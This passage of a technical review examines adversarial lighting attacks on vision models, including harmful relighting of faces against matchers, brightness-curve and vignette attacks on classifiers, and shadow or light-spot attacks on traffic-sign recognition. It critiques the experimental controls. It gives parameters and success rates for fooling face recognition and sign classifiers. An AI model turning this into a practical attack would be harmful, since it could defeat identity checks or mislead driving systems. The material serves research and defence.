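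The strongest attack raises BRISQUE from 33.48 to 44.68, which shows that it visibly damages the images. CelebA faces attacked at a budget of 0.4 still score better than unaltered VGGFace2 photographs, which score 41.70. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 the score hardly changes, as expected, because BRISQUE is insensitive to smooth changes in lighting. The rise at larger budgets suggests that parts of the face have turned black or white, or that the quotient has amplified noise in the shadows.

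The largest budget may also allow the search to dim the whole face. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, relight faces with DPR and hold the first coefficient, which sets overall brightness, at 1 to avoid poor lighting. Zhang's group also estimated light with DPR. If their coefficients follow the same scale, a budget of 0.8 lets the first one fall to 0.2, which would remove most of the evenly spread light. Zhang's group reported neither the brightness of the attacked faces nor a test of whether people could still recognise them. The results at 0.4 are therefore better evidence of a weakness specific to the matcher. At that budget the attack lowers the AUC by 0.10, while random light of the same size lowers it by only 0.004.

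### Which light directions did most harm

To see which light directions matter, Zhang and colleagues rendered a matte ball under the original light and under the harmful light, then marked the point where the two images differed most. They repeated this for every attacked face and counted the marks in each region of the ball. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, the marks clustered at four positions around the centre. At 0.4 and 0.8, they were more spread out, with the most at the bottom, which the team interpreted as a special sensitivity to light from below. People also find faces lit from below harder to recognise.

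The four positions may come partly from the shape of the budget. Three of the nine coefficients describe how the light differs from left to right, top to bottom, and front to back. The search moves each coefficient by the same amount per step, so if the gradient keeps its direction, all three reach the limit together. Their combined effect points along a diagonal, such as up, right and forward. Four such diagonals point out of the front of the ball, towards the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. Other coefficients shift the peak somewhat, but a search against any matcher would tend to produce marks in these places. Zhang's team also remarks that the light in one example runs from north-west to south-east, which is such a diagonal.

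Drawing the same map for random lights at the limits of the budget would distinguish between the two explanations. If those marks also form four clusters, the clusters are not evidence about FaceNet. Limiting the total length of the change instead of each coefficient would remove the preference for diagonals.

The concentration at the bottom is harder to explain this way, because the budget applies equally to top and bottom. But the map records only the size of the difference, so a mark at the bottom can mean that the search either added or removed light from below. In a room lit from above, the underside of the chin is lit mostly by reflections from the floor and clothes, and removing that light would also leave a mark at the bottom. The map also counts where the light changed most, but doesn't measure how much each change lowered the similarity.

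The paper includes a few faces relit from sensitive and insensitive directions, and the similarity scores are lower for the sensitive directions. A fuller test would move one lamp of fixed strength around the head in equal steps and record the score at each position. That would need no gradient and would give a map that a camera installer could use.

### The robotic-lamp test

Zhang's team then tried to reproduce a harmful light in a real room. They photographed a volunteer with a fixed camera, computed a harmful light for the photograph, and attached a bulb to a robotic arm. The arm had to put the bulb where it would best imitate that light.

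After each photograph, the software estimated the nine coefficients of the current light and drew a matte ball lit by it. The brightest point on the ball gave the direction of the bulb, and the size of the bright area around that point gave its distance. The software compared this ball with one drawn under the target light, moved the arm to reduce the difference, and repeated this until the two matched.

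FaceNet gave these similarities to a reference photograph of the volunteer:

| Photograph | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|
| Original light | 0.7099 |
| Harmful light, digital version | 0.3107 |
| Harmful light, real bulb | 0.5896 |

The bulb produced 30% of the drop that the digital version predicted. Some loss was likely, because a single bulb offers far less control than nine coefficients. The arm can change the bulb's direction and distance, but it can't soften the light from one side or add a second source. The bulb also can't remove light already in the room, while the search can lower any coefficient and may even produce negative light values. The real photograph also contains highlights and cast shadows, which the quotient formula leaves out.

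The test had only one volunteer, so it shows that a real lamp placed by this method can lower a matcher's score for at least one face. It can't establish a success rate or whether the effect depends on face shape or skin tone. The team reports no threshold, so it is unclear whether FaceNet would have rejected the volunteer at a score of 0.5896. A system would still accept the photograph with a threshold of 0.5, but not with one of 0.65.

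Two easy additions would have made the result much stronger. Several photographs under the original light would show how much the score varies with small changes in pose and expression, which may account for part of the 0.12 drop. Photographs with the bulb at random positions would show whether the computed position lowered the score more than other positions did. The team says that random relighting affected the score only slightly, but describes no run in which the arm placed the bulb at random.

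### Tests on newer matchers

FaceNet dates from 2015 and is no longer among the best matchers, but ArcFace is still widely used. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* calls ArcFace the standard open baseline and tests it beside newer models such as TopoFR and LVFace, which is a transformer. The tests from 2024 to 2026 examine how well such models perform under varied light, but none repeats Zhang's search for a harmful light direction and then measures how often the newer matchers fail to recognise the person.

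The broadest comparison is by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, who tested 19 models and three commercial services on altered photographs. Each model had to decide whether two faces belonged to the same person. These are the accuracies for four of them, averaged over five strengths of each alteration:

| Model | Unaltered | Brightness altered | Contrast altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.23% | 98.20% | 84.64% |
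| ArcFace | 99.50% | 99.05% | 92.92% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 99.50% | 94.75% |
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 99.73% | 99.10% |

The newer models are more robust, and AdaFace loses less than one percentage point even when the contrast changes. Changing only the brightness barely affects any of the four models. These edits apply the same adjustment to the whole image, whereas a lamp to one side brightens one cheek and darkens the other. AdaFace's result, though encouraging, therefore doesn't show that the model would withstand a change in light direction.

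Commercial services often failed before matching. With altered contrast, Alibaba's service rejected 35% of the samples, often because it found no face, while Tencent's rejected 4.6%. Alibaba's service was 99.8% accurate on the samples it accepted. Zhang's scores cover only the matching stage, so a harmful light might do more damage to a complete system than to matching alone, or might trigger a request for another photograph.

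Ordinary differences in brightness have a much smaller effect than the attacks. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied police photographs of women with an ArcFace-type matcher. When they kept only the 1,000 pairs per group with the most closely matched brightness, the average similarity between photographs of the same person rose by 4.2% for white women and 1.4% for Black women. Zhang's robotic lamp lowered its volunteer's score by 17%. However, the police photographs were taken under roughly controlled light, so they contain few of the extreme lighting directions an attacker might choose. The unequal gains suggest that tests of harmful light should report results separately for different groups.

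Photographs taken under real lamps provide more direct evidence about light. *LFD* (2026) uses them to test face recognition with lensless cameras, which record a scrambled pattern that software turns into a picture. Changes in illumination and extreme head poses reduced accuracy more than changes of expression did. Reconstructing the picture also introduces errors, so these results don't carry over directly to a phone or door camera.

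The work closest to Zhang's attack, by Lyu and colleagues, uses lighting changes to protect photographs from face-swapping programs. Such a program takes the identity from one person's photograph and puts it onto another person's picture, usually with the help of a face matcher. Lyu and colleagues alter the first photograph so that the program extracts the wrong identity. They search seven of the nine lighting coefficients, penalise values that are rare in ordinary portraits, and can add a small amount of pixel noise. The search uses eight versions of ArcFace and does not use the face-swapping program itself.

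They counted a success when a search of 1,000 faces with the swapped picture no longer returned the original person first. On the program MegaGAN, this happened in 1.6% of cases without any attack, 44.4% with noise alone, 53.6% with relighting alone and 79.6% with both. The noise could change a pixel by at most 2% of the full range. Raising that limit to 5% increased the success rate of noise alone to 62.8%, above the 53.6% for relighting alone.

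Lyu's results are the best recent evidence that a harmful light found on ArcFace models can also work against systems the attacker has never seen. The search could not change the coefficient for overall brightness, which weakens the objection that such attacks merely darken the face. But the comparison on MegaGAN includes no random relighting, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed. The success rate measures whether a swapped picture lost the person's identity, which is a different failure from a door camera rejecting its owner.

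Many viewers also noticed the alterations. In a study with 72 participants, 34.5% of the ratings for images with both relighting and noise were in the top two of five levels for noticeable artefacts, compared with 7.4% for the originals. A user who wants to protect a holiday photograph may accept these artefacts. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras and software, still uses Zhang's attack as its example of harmful lighting against ordinary two-dimensional face recognition.

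## Brightness curves and vignettes on ordinary photographs

Relighting a face requires an estimate of its shape, and relighting a rendered object requires a complete 3D model. Most photographs come with neither. An attacker can instead edit the brightness of the pixels directly, as the brightness slider in a photo app does. Such edits can be made to any picture and often fool classifiers, but they only partly imitate a change in lighting.

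The main example is the Adversarial Lightness Attack (*ALA*; Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a white-box attack that changes how light or dark each pixel is without changing its colour values.

### How ALA bends the lightness curve

The program first converts the photograph from red, green and blue into Lab, a colour system with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (a, from green to red, and b, from blue to yellow). It rescales L to run from 0 to 1, changes it, and recombines it with the original a and b.

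A curve F replaces each lightness value x with a new value F(x). The curve has T straight pieces of equal width, and each piece has a number θ that sets its slope. For a value x that falls in piece t,

F(x) = (T / Σθ) · [θₜ · (x − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θₜ₋₁)/T],

where Σθ is the sum of all the θs. The bracket adds the rise within the current piece to the full rise of the pieces before it. The factor in front makes the curve end at exactly 1. If all the θs are equal, F(x) = x and the photograph stays the same.

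For a curve with four pieces and θ = (1, 2, 0.5, 0.5), the θ values add up to 4, so the factor in front is 1. A pixel with lightness 0.7 falls in the third piece and gets the value 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) + (1 + 2)/4 = 0.85. The table also includes a curve with one negative value, θ = (2, 2, −1, 1).

| Original lightness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
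| Curve with a falling piece | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The rising curve brightens the middle tones and keeps the pixels in the same order from darkest to lightest. The curve that falls over part of its range makes the mid-grey pixel brighter than two pixels that were originally lighter.

ALA divides the curve into 64 pieces and searches for up to 100 rounds. Each round applies the curve, runs the classifier and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the 64 θs. The loss compares the classifier's score for the correct label with its highest score for a wrong one. As with the triangles of a rendered object, many pixels depend on the same θ, so opposite contributions to its gradient from different parts of the picture partly cancel.

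Huang and colleagues first required every θ to be positive, the usual rule in image enhancement. This version succeeded about ten percentage points less often than rival attacks, so they dropped the rule and started each search from random θs between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of from the unaltered photograph. The images then looked unnatural, so the team added two restraints. One keeps every lightness value between the darkest and brightest values of the original. The other rewards θs far from zero, because a θ near zero makes its piece of the curve nearly flat, which merges different tones into one featureless patch.

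The reward for large θs constrains the curve only weakly. The curve's formula divides by the sum of the θs, so doubling them all doubles the reward without changing the curve. When the team added only this term to the rising curve, the success rate fell slightly, from 84.33% to 83.65%, and the image-quality scores improved slightly.

### Success rates with and without the restraints

The main test used 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each category, and four convolutional classifiers. The final version of ALA fooled ResNet50 on 97.53% of images, DenseNet121 on 96.19%, VGG19 on 98.97% and MobileNet-v2 on 99.14%. On 1,095 photographs of places, such as rooms and landscapes, it succeeded on 96% to 99%. Different versions of the curve, all optimised against ResNet50, gave these results on ImageNet:

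| Version | Fooled ResNet50 | Also fooled VGG19 | LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 84.33% | 24.37% | 0.072 |
| Rising curve, both restraints | 73.96% | 13.51% | 0.039 |
| Falling pieces and random start, no restraints | 99.04% | 63.98% | 0.195 |
| Final version: falling pieces, random start, both restraints | 97.53% | 44.08% | 0.124 |

The rising curve with both restraints is closest to an ordinary photo edit, and it still fooled ResNet50 on about three in four images. The final version fooled the model more often because it reorders tones, which photo editors rarely do on purpose.

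Huang and colleagues also report that very faint pixel noise, limited to 2 grey levels, fooled the other networks on only 4% to 7% of images. Mistakes on unaltered photographs therefore can't explain much of ALA's transfer, which ranged from 19% to 45%. General fragility to odd tones might explain more of it, but the paper doesn't include a control with random curves, which would settle the question.

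The attack already produces most of the data needed for a comparison with random curves. Each search starts from a random curve and tests the image before the first gradient step, so the share of images misclassified in that first round would measure the effect of a single random curve. Because ALA succeeds if any of its 100 rounds does, the fairest comparison would use 100 random curves per image. By the earlier √n estimate, a search over 64 numbers should outperform chance by a factor of about 8.

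Standard tone curves offer a rough substitute for the control. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), a logarithmic curve misled ResNet50 on 6% of images and a gamma correction of 5 on 39%, both without any search. Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power. A power of 5 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.03, and the inverse power turns it into 0.87, so this is an extreme edit. ALA's rising curve did about twice as well, which suggests that the search matters, although ALA had up to 100 attempts per image and the fixed curves had one. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) also reports high success with brightness changes chosen without using any neural network, which is another reason to want the control.

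### Naturalness without human ratings

Huang and colleagues argue that people readily accept unusual patterns of light and shade, but they report no human ratings. They rely on automatic scores, mainly NIQE. ALA's images score about 28.6 on NIQE, while images from the other attacks that allow large, visible changes score between 38 and 45.

The NIQE result is weak evidence because the scores in this experiment are odd. The images with the faintest noise are almost identical to the originals and score about 47, so the originals probably score about the same. Images from a stronger attack, with noise that is visible on close inspection, score about 30. If visible noise improves the score that much, a low score can't mean that an image looks natural. ALA's advantage also disappeared in a later test. *Light as Deception* (2025) applied ALA to a captioning model, where it did less damage than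 any rival, and NIQE rose from 9.53 for the clean images to 9.81.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution, because it found that automatic measures matched human judgement poorly. In the study, 346 people rated unaltered photographs and the output of six attacks that recolour or regenerate photographs, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, and attacked ones between −0.52 and −1.69. The attack that looked most obviously altered to people came first on a combined ranking of automatic measures. Even the best automatic measure seldom correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings.

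ALA was not among the six attacks, and it may do better because it doesn't produce unnatural colors such as purple rivers. Fazlija's participants were also looking for edits, so they could flag a brightened holiday photograph that might arouse no suspicion on a website full of filtered pictures. Only human raters could confirm this.

### Why a curve cannot move a lamp

A tone edit applies one curve to the whole picture, so pixels with the same value get the same new value regardless of where they are or what they show. The effect of relighting, however, depends on which way each surface faces.

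The folded card and the flat sheet from the earlier examples show the difference when they appear in the same photograph. Both facets of the card have albedo 0.8, and the sheet has albedo 0.8 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The lamp first shines straight at the sheet and the card's first facet. It then moves 60 degrees to face the second facet.

| Surface | Lamp in first position | Lamp in second position |
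|---|---|---|
| Card, first facet | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Card, second facet | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sheet, left half | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sheet, right half | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The second facet and the right half of the sheet both start at a brightness of 0.4, but one rises to 0.8 and the other falls to 0.2. No brightness curve F can produce both changes, however many pieces it has, because F(0.4) has only one value.

A curve can imitate a change of exposure. If every lamp dims by half, or the shutter stays open for half as long, every pixel receives half as much light. Lab lightness follows roughly the cube root of the light, so halving the light lowers a lightness of 1.00 to 0.76, 0.60 to 0.44 and 0.30 to 0.21. These pairs lie on one smooth rising curve. A single number controls this change, so it is simple enough for researchers to certify that a model withstands it over a whole range.

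ALA doesn't reproduce even this change exactly. Halving the light also shrinks the a and b channels by about 21%, while ALA keeps them fixed, so the pixels it darkens look more strongly coloured than they would in dim light. Huang and colleagues list over-saturation among the faults of their unrestrained images. Their description of the range restraint implies that the curve spans the range between the image's darkest and brightest pixels. If so, those pixels keep their original values and the final version can't dim a whole photograph, which rules out the objection that the attack only dims the image.

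Huang and colleagues defend the falling pieces of the brightness curve by pointing out that real lamps often reverse which of two surfaces is brighter, as with the folded card. But a lamp does this to particular surfaces because of where they are and how they face. A falling piece reverses the brightness order of every pair of pixels within a certain band of lightness, whether they show sky, skin or furniture. Except in very simple scenes, that happens only in photo editing.

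*RetouchUAA* (Xie, He and Fang, 2023) accordingly groups ALA with attacks that resemble retouching. Its own attack first undoes the camera's brightness encoding, making pixel values proportional to the light in the scene again, and then applies a sequence of edits such as changes to hue and white balance. It fooled three networks on at least 98.6% of images. Some edits affect only parts of a picture, but their masks select pixels by colour, not position, so the edits don't follow the direction of any light. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with a camera's processing or editing software, which is a more realistic way to apply a tone curve than setting up lamps.

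Huang's team did test their attack with lamps. They photographed 50 objects, computed an ALA image of each with a simpler 16-piece curve, and then arranged the lighting by hand until the scene resembled that image. The classifier misclassified 80% of the new photographs. In their published example, a photograph of a cup, the main difference is that the shadows of the cup and some bookshelves are darker.

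That rate shows that rearranged lighting can fool a classifier, but it provides little evidence about the curve. No lamp can reproduce an arbitrary curve, so each real scene matched its target only loosely. The test also lacked a random-lighting control, and the team doesn't say how many arrangements it tried per object.

### Vignettes that imitate a lens

Lenses usually pass less light to the corners of a picture than to its centre, an effect called vignetting. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, turned it into an attack. They multiply each pixel by a gain

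V = A · G · T, with A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)² and G = 1 − αR,

where R is the pixel's distance from the centre, f is the focal length, α sets the strength of a further darkening towards the edge, and T describes the tilt of the camera. At a distance of half the focal length, A is 0.64, and at the full focal length it is 0.25.

Unlike a tone curve, vignetting depends on a pixel's position in the image, and a real lens can produce it. It still isn't relighting, because the dark corners stay fixed to the frame as the camera turns, and a wall and a ball at the same place in the picture darken equally.

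The lens version of the attack searches over only four numbers: f, α and two that describe the tilt. On DEV, a set of photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, it fooled four networks on 9% to 21% of images. A second version chooses G separately for each pixel, with a penalty that keeps the central region close to the lens formula. Its success rate was 97% to 99%.

Most of that improvement comes from allowing gains that a lens would not produce. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 separate gains, and the formula doesn't require neighbouring gains to be similar. One step of the search can change a pixel of value 200 by up to 2.5 grey levels in either direction, independently of the pixel beside it. Near the corners, this version is closer to a noise attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. The 9% to 21% figure is a better estimate of what a vignette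 can do, but it also lacks a control, because the search starts from an image whose corners are already darkened.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether Zero-DCE, a program that corrects poor lighting, could undo the pixel-by-pixel version of the attack. On small ImageNet pictures, the attack cut ResNet50's accuracy from 66.06% to 19.72%, and correction raised it only to 29.40%. They interpret this as robustness to vignetting correction, but a smooth correction would also fail to remove fine noise. Their transfer results need checking because the rates for images made against ResNet50 are 37% to 41% in the text but 20% to 24% in the table.

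### EdgeFool and fine detail

*EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019) also edits only the lightness channel, but it targets fine detail. For each photograph, it trains a small network to produce a smoothed version. It subtracts this version from the original to isolate details such as fur, leaves and outlines, then amplifies them and adds them back. The training adjusts the smoothing until the sharpened picture fools the classifier.

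More than 99% of the images made for ResNet-50 fooled it, and 52% also fooled AlexNet. The team left a formal test with human viewers to future work. In the captioning experiments of *Light as Deception*, EdgeFool raised NIQE from 9.53 to 20.00, as expected from an edit to fine texture.

EdgeFool edits each pixel according to its neighbours, so it can treat equal pixels differently. This is still not relighting, because a lamp held close to a wall brings out detail only where the surface is uneven, while EdgeFool sharpens the print on a flat page as readily as the grain of rough plaster.

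## Traffic signs under shadow, sunlight and headlights

A tone curve adjusts every part of a photograph in the same way, while a shadow darkens only one region. Shadows are therefore better suited to attacking flat road signs, which soft light can only change as a whole. Two groups have searched for the positions where a patch of shade or light most misleads a model. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) move a dark triangle over the sign in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, and Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) move a bright circle in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*.

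Both attacks are black-box and rely on the classifier's confidence scores. Both papers use two datasets of photographs, LISA and GTSRB. LISA has 47 types of US sign, of which only the 16 most common are used, and GTSRB has 43 types of German sign.

### A triangle of shade

Zhong defines a shadow by the six coordinates of a triangle's corners and a darkening factor k. The program converts the picture to Lab colour space and multiplies the lightness of every sign pixel inside the triangle by k, leaving the two colour channels unchanged. At k = 0.43, a pixel of lightness 80 drops to about 34.

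The attack doesn't search over k, which depends on the weather and the place, and which the team measures from a real shadow on the sign. It searches only for the six coordinates that minimise

p(correct label | sign with this shadow),

and it stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

The team first tried to estimate from queries how the score changes when a corner of the triangle moves slightly. The estimates tended to vanish or explode, probably because a small move either switches a pixel from lit to shaded or changes nothing. The team then switched to particle swarm optimisation, which doesn't need these estimates. A group of candidate triangles moves through the possible positions, and each candidate moves towards both its own best position so far and the group's best. If the search fails, it restarts from new random triangles, for up to five runs in total.

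The results below cover the test images of both collections, except those where the sign was already dark. The second column converts k into the share of light that would remain on white paint, because lightness falls much more slowly than light. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| k | Light left on white paint | LISA fooled | GTSRB fooled | Queries, LISA | Queries, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
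| 0.20 | 3% | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.43 | 13% | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.60 | 28% | 88.81% | 80.36% | 196 | 232 |
| 0.70 | 41% | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because a shadow that leaves 41% of the light is mild, and a person could easily read a sign under it. The top row is weaker evidence of what the search adds. An average of 27 queries gives a swarm little chance to improve on its random starting triangles, so randomly placed shadows of that depth would probably often fool the LISA classifier too. The paper doesn't report how often the starting triangles succeeded, which would have served as a random-lighting control. By the earlier √n estimate, a search over six numbers should beat chance by a factor of only about 2.4.

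Shadows with more complicated shapes worked slightly better than triangles. Nine-sided shadows fooled the classifiers on 99.59% of LISA images and 97.59% of GTSRB images, but Zhong and colleagues used triangles because the other shapes looked unnatural and would be harder to produce with a real object.

### What makes a shadow plausible

A simulated shadow can be wrong in its shape, its colour, the softness of its edge or its consistency with the sun's position. Zhong's simulation handles shape well. A straight edge casts a straight shadow on a flat surface, so any triangle the search finds could be cast with a suitably cut piece of card.

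Its treatment of colour is weaker. To justify changing only lightness, the team compared shaded and lit areas in 400 photographs. The shaded areas had on average 0.43 times the lightness, 0.99 times the a value (green to red) and 0.90 times the b value (blue to yellow). These colour ratios can hide a visible change. The team excluded signs with an average lightness below 120, which implies that the program stored each channel on a scale of 0 to 255. On that scale a neutral grey is 128 in both colour channels, so even a clear change of colour leaves the ratio close to 1. A drop in b from 128 to 115, a ratio of 0.90, is a visible shift towards blue. Real outdoor shadows do look bluish, because light from the sky still reaches them.

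This simplification distorts strong colours most. If the light on a red sign falls to 13%, the sign's distance from grey in the a channel should shrink by about half, but the simulation keeps the full value, which makes the shaded red too vivid. The error hardly matters for a black and white speed-limit sign.

The simulated shadow also has a perfectly sharp edge. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so the edge of a real shadow blurs by roughly 9 millimetres for every metre between the object and the sign. If a sign 60 centimetres across fills a picture 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2 centimetres. The shadow of an object one metre away then has a blur narrower than one pixel, and the simulation is accurate. A roof or a branch 20 metres away casts a shadow with a blur about 19 centimetres wide, or ten pixels. The success rates that Zhong and colleagues report therefore apply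 to shadows from something close to the sign. The softer shadows of trees and buildings might do less harm, although the paper presents shadow as a common natural phenomenon.

The main search also doesn't check whether the shadow is consistent with the sun's position. In a close-up of a sign, a single triangular shadow rarely contradicts anything else in the image. In a wider street scene, other shadows would show where the sun is, and a sign facing away from it could have no sunlit part.

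In a separate simulation, the team calculated the sun's position and followed a shadow across eight German speed-limit signs over ten minutes. The classifier mislabeled each sign for a period ranging from dozens of seconds to several minutes. For a sign with a limit of 30, the error lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds, during which the predicted limit changed from 80 to 20. A harmful shadow that arises by chance would therefore usually move on within minutes, but it could return at about the same time the next day.

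### Real shadows on real signs

For the physical tests, the search had to find a triangle that would still work as the camera moved. It averaged the classifier's score over the original picture and ten copies with random changes in blur, viewing angle, brightness and k. A second search then adjusted the triangle so that the classifier kept giving the same wrong label, because a system that takes a majority vote over many frames could recover if the wrong label kept changing.

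Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues filmed one US speed-limit sign, with a limit of 25, as the camera moved towards it. The classifier misread all 220 frames and gave the label "speed limit 35" on 95.91% of them. Four more signs, lit by a torch in a dark stairwell, gave these results over 100 frames each:

| Limit shown on the sign | Frames misread | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | Limit of 35, on 88% of frames |
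| 30 | 100% | Limit of 35, on 93% of frames |
| 35 | 95% | Limit of 30, on 71% of frames |
| 45 | 100% | "Signal ahead", on 76% of frames |

These tests show that the effect occurs with a real camera and a real shadow, but the outdoor test covers only one sign, filmed on one approach. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 220 frames are not independent trials. The paper gives no distances or viewing angles for either test and describes no comparison film with a randomly placed shadow.

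### A circle of light

Hsiao's attack searches over only three numbers, a circle's radius and the two coordinates of its centre. The search aims to maximise the classifier's loss, which is high when the correct label gets low confidence.

The lit part of the sign needs a different treatment from a shadow. As Hsiao and colleagues show with a photograph, raising the lightness channel alone misses the change of saturation on red paint and the reflections on black paint. They trained a neural network to predict what the light adds to each picture:

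x̃ = x + G(x, M),

where M marks the circle and G is the network's output. For the digital tests, the network learned from artificial examples. The team took four pictures of each type of sign, adjusted lightness and colour by hand until the lit area looked right, and repeated the effect at random positions and sizes. The "sunlight" in these tests is therefore the team's visual judgement, with no measured light behind it.

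The attack places the circle by zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates slopes from queries alone. Suppose the loss is 1.20 with the circle where it is, 1.26 with it one pixel further right, and 1.12 with it one pixel further up. The estimated slopes are 0.06 and −0.08, with a combined length of 0.10. A five-pixel step in the direction of steepest increase then moves the circle three pixels right and four pixels down. Adjusting the radius too would take a fourth query per step, so 120 queries would allow about 30 steps.

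Zhong's group had abandoned gradient-based search for shadows. Hsiao's team made it work by restarting from a random position whenever the gradient was nearly zero. Their published map of the loss for one sign shows clear peaks for the search to climb. In their own comparison, the method does slightly worse than a swarm or random-restart search at first but overtakes both with more queries.

They tested two classifiers per collection and split the photographs into bright (day) and dark (night), leaving out the very darkest and those in between.

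| Collection and classifier | Day, 40 queries | Day, 120 queries | Night, 40 queries | Night, 120 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, first | 50.4% | 65.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, second | 49.2% | 60.9% | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| LISA, first | 76.0% | 82.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% |
| LISA, second | 63.8% | 73.0% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

The night results need a random control more than the day results do, but the paper gives no success rate for random circles. On the first GTSRB classifier, tripling the number of queries raised the attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point. If about ten steps are enough to reach nearly the full success rate, a bright circle almost anywhere on a dark sign may be enough to fool the classifier.

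Hsiao and colleagues suggest that night made little difference on LISA because many of its training pictures were taken in the dark. Their figures support this only for the first classifier. The figure for the second rose 25.8 percentage points, from 73.0% by day to 98.8% at night, compared with rises of 29.1 and 32.5 points for the two GTSRB classifiers.

These rates depend on how thoroughly the attack searches. With 120 queries, circles fooled the LISA classifier on 63.2% of a small sample and ellipses on 50.5%. Every circle is also an ellipse, so a complete search over ellipses would do at least as well. But an ellipse has five parameters instead of three, and 120 queries were too few to search them fully.

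### Mirrors, torches and the missing headlights

The outdoor tests used four working signs on a university campus, lit by sunlight reflected from a round mirror during the day and by a torch at night. The team filmed each sign with and without the added light and retrained the network on the footage so that the simulation matched the sign and light source. The classifier misclassified all four signs under both lights. For a "general caution" sign, its confidence in the wrong label was 62% by day and 99% at night.

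The attack succeeded on all four signs, but four is a small sample, and the light was fitted to each sign beforehand. The results are labels for individual pictures. The main text gives no distances or angles and does not describe a moving camera approaching the signs.

Hsiao's introduction describes a hypothetical car that misreads a stop sign because of its own headlights. The physical tests include no headlights, and a torch is a poor substitute, so whether ordinary headlights cause such errors remains untested. At normal distances a headlamp beam is much wider than a sign, so it brightens the whole face instead of drawing a circle on it. Road signs also have retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source, so how bright a sign appears depends on how close the lamp is to the camera. A torch held to one side of the camera therefore produces a different image from headlights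 just below it.

### From a sign classifier to a car

The classifiers in both papers receive a picture of one sign and choose from a few dozen labels, but a car has to find the sign first. Zhong's outdoor test leaves out this stage because the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame. A shadow might make a detector miss the sign, which would be a different failure from mislabeling it, or the detector might crop the sign slightly differently and so weaken the attack.

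The attacker also needs scores from the target model, but a production car shows at most the speed limit it has read, without confidence values. The attacker would therefore have to run the search on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the car's model. Neither paper reports a transfer rate from one sign classifier to another.

Cars also combine many frames. Zhong's second search was designed to defeat a majority vote across frames, and it would have done so on the outdoor film. But many commercial systems use spatial memory, so once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result for that place even if later frames disagree. Researchers who tried existing physical attacks on commercial sign recognition found much lower success rates overall than expected, and they identify this memory as one likely cause.

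Which frames matter depends on how the system stores or combines its readings. In the stairwell, the classifier read the "speed limit 35" sign correctly on 5 of the 100 frames. A majority vote would ignore those five. A system that stores the first confident reading could keep the right answer if one of them came early, but it would help the attacker if that first reading were wrong. A success rate averaged over frames can't distinguish these cases, so a test on a car should report what the system finally displays or does.

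Some cars also compare the camera's reading with the speed limit on a digital map. If the camera read 35 where the map gave 25, the comparison would reveal the mismatch, but the map wouldn't provide this check at temporary roadworks. Two papers about small classifiers therefore show a weakness in one component, but they can't be used to estimate how often a car would act on the wrong limit.

### Driving systems under difficult light

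The most relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 use glare, flashing lamps and shadows on the road to study how driving systems detect lanes and other vehicles. None of them tests a production car on a traffic sign with a shadow or light spot chosen by an adversarial search.

In *PaniCar*, the study closest to commercial hardware, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated why Teslas with Autopilot engaged had crashed into parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. They recorded video with seven commercial driver-assistance cameras, including one from a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four public object detectors on the footage. In one video, a parked car's emergency lights were off for 15 seconds and flashing for 15 seconds. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights were flashing, the scores fluctuated, and three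 detectors' scores fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, a detector's score was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

Light from the flashing lamps scatters inside the camera lens and changes the tones of the whole car from frame to frame. This is mainly a problem in the dark. Adding object tracking across frames did not solve it, so combining frames does not necessarily protect a system from bad light.

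Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their test combined a real car's camera with software from other developers. They warn that their explanation of the crashes may be wrong. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, told the researchers in a reply that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights.

Lane detection has a weakness closer to Zhong's. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) examines bright stripes that form on a road when sunlight passes through gaps in an opaque barrier. Lane detectors often try to remove shadows first, using brightness to identify shaded areas. This step contributes to the error because it leaves the bright stripe inside a shadow intact, and the stripe's shape and contrast then resemble those of a painted line.

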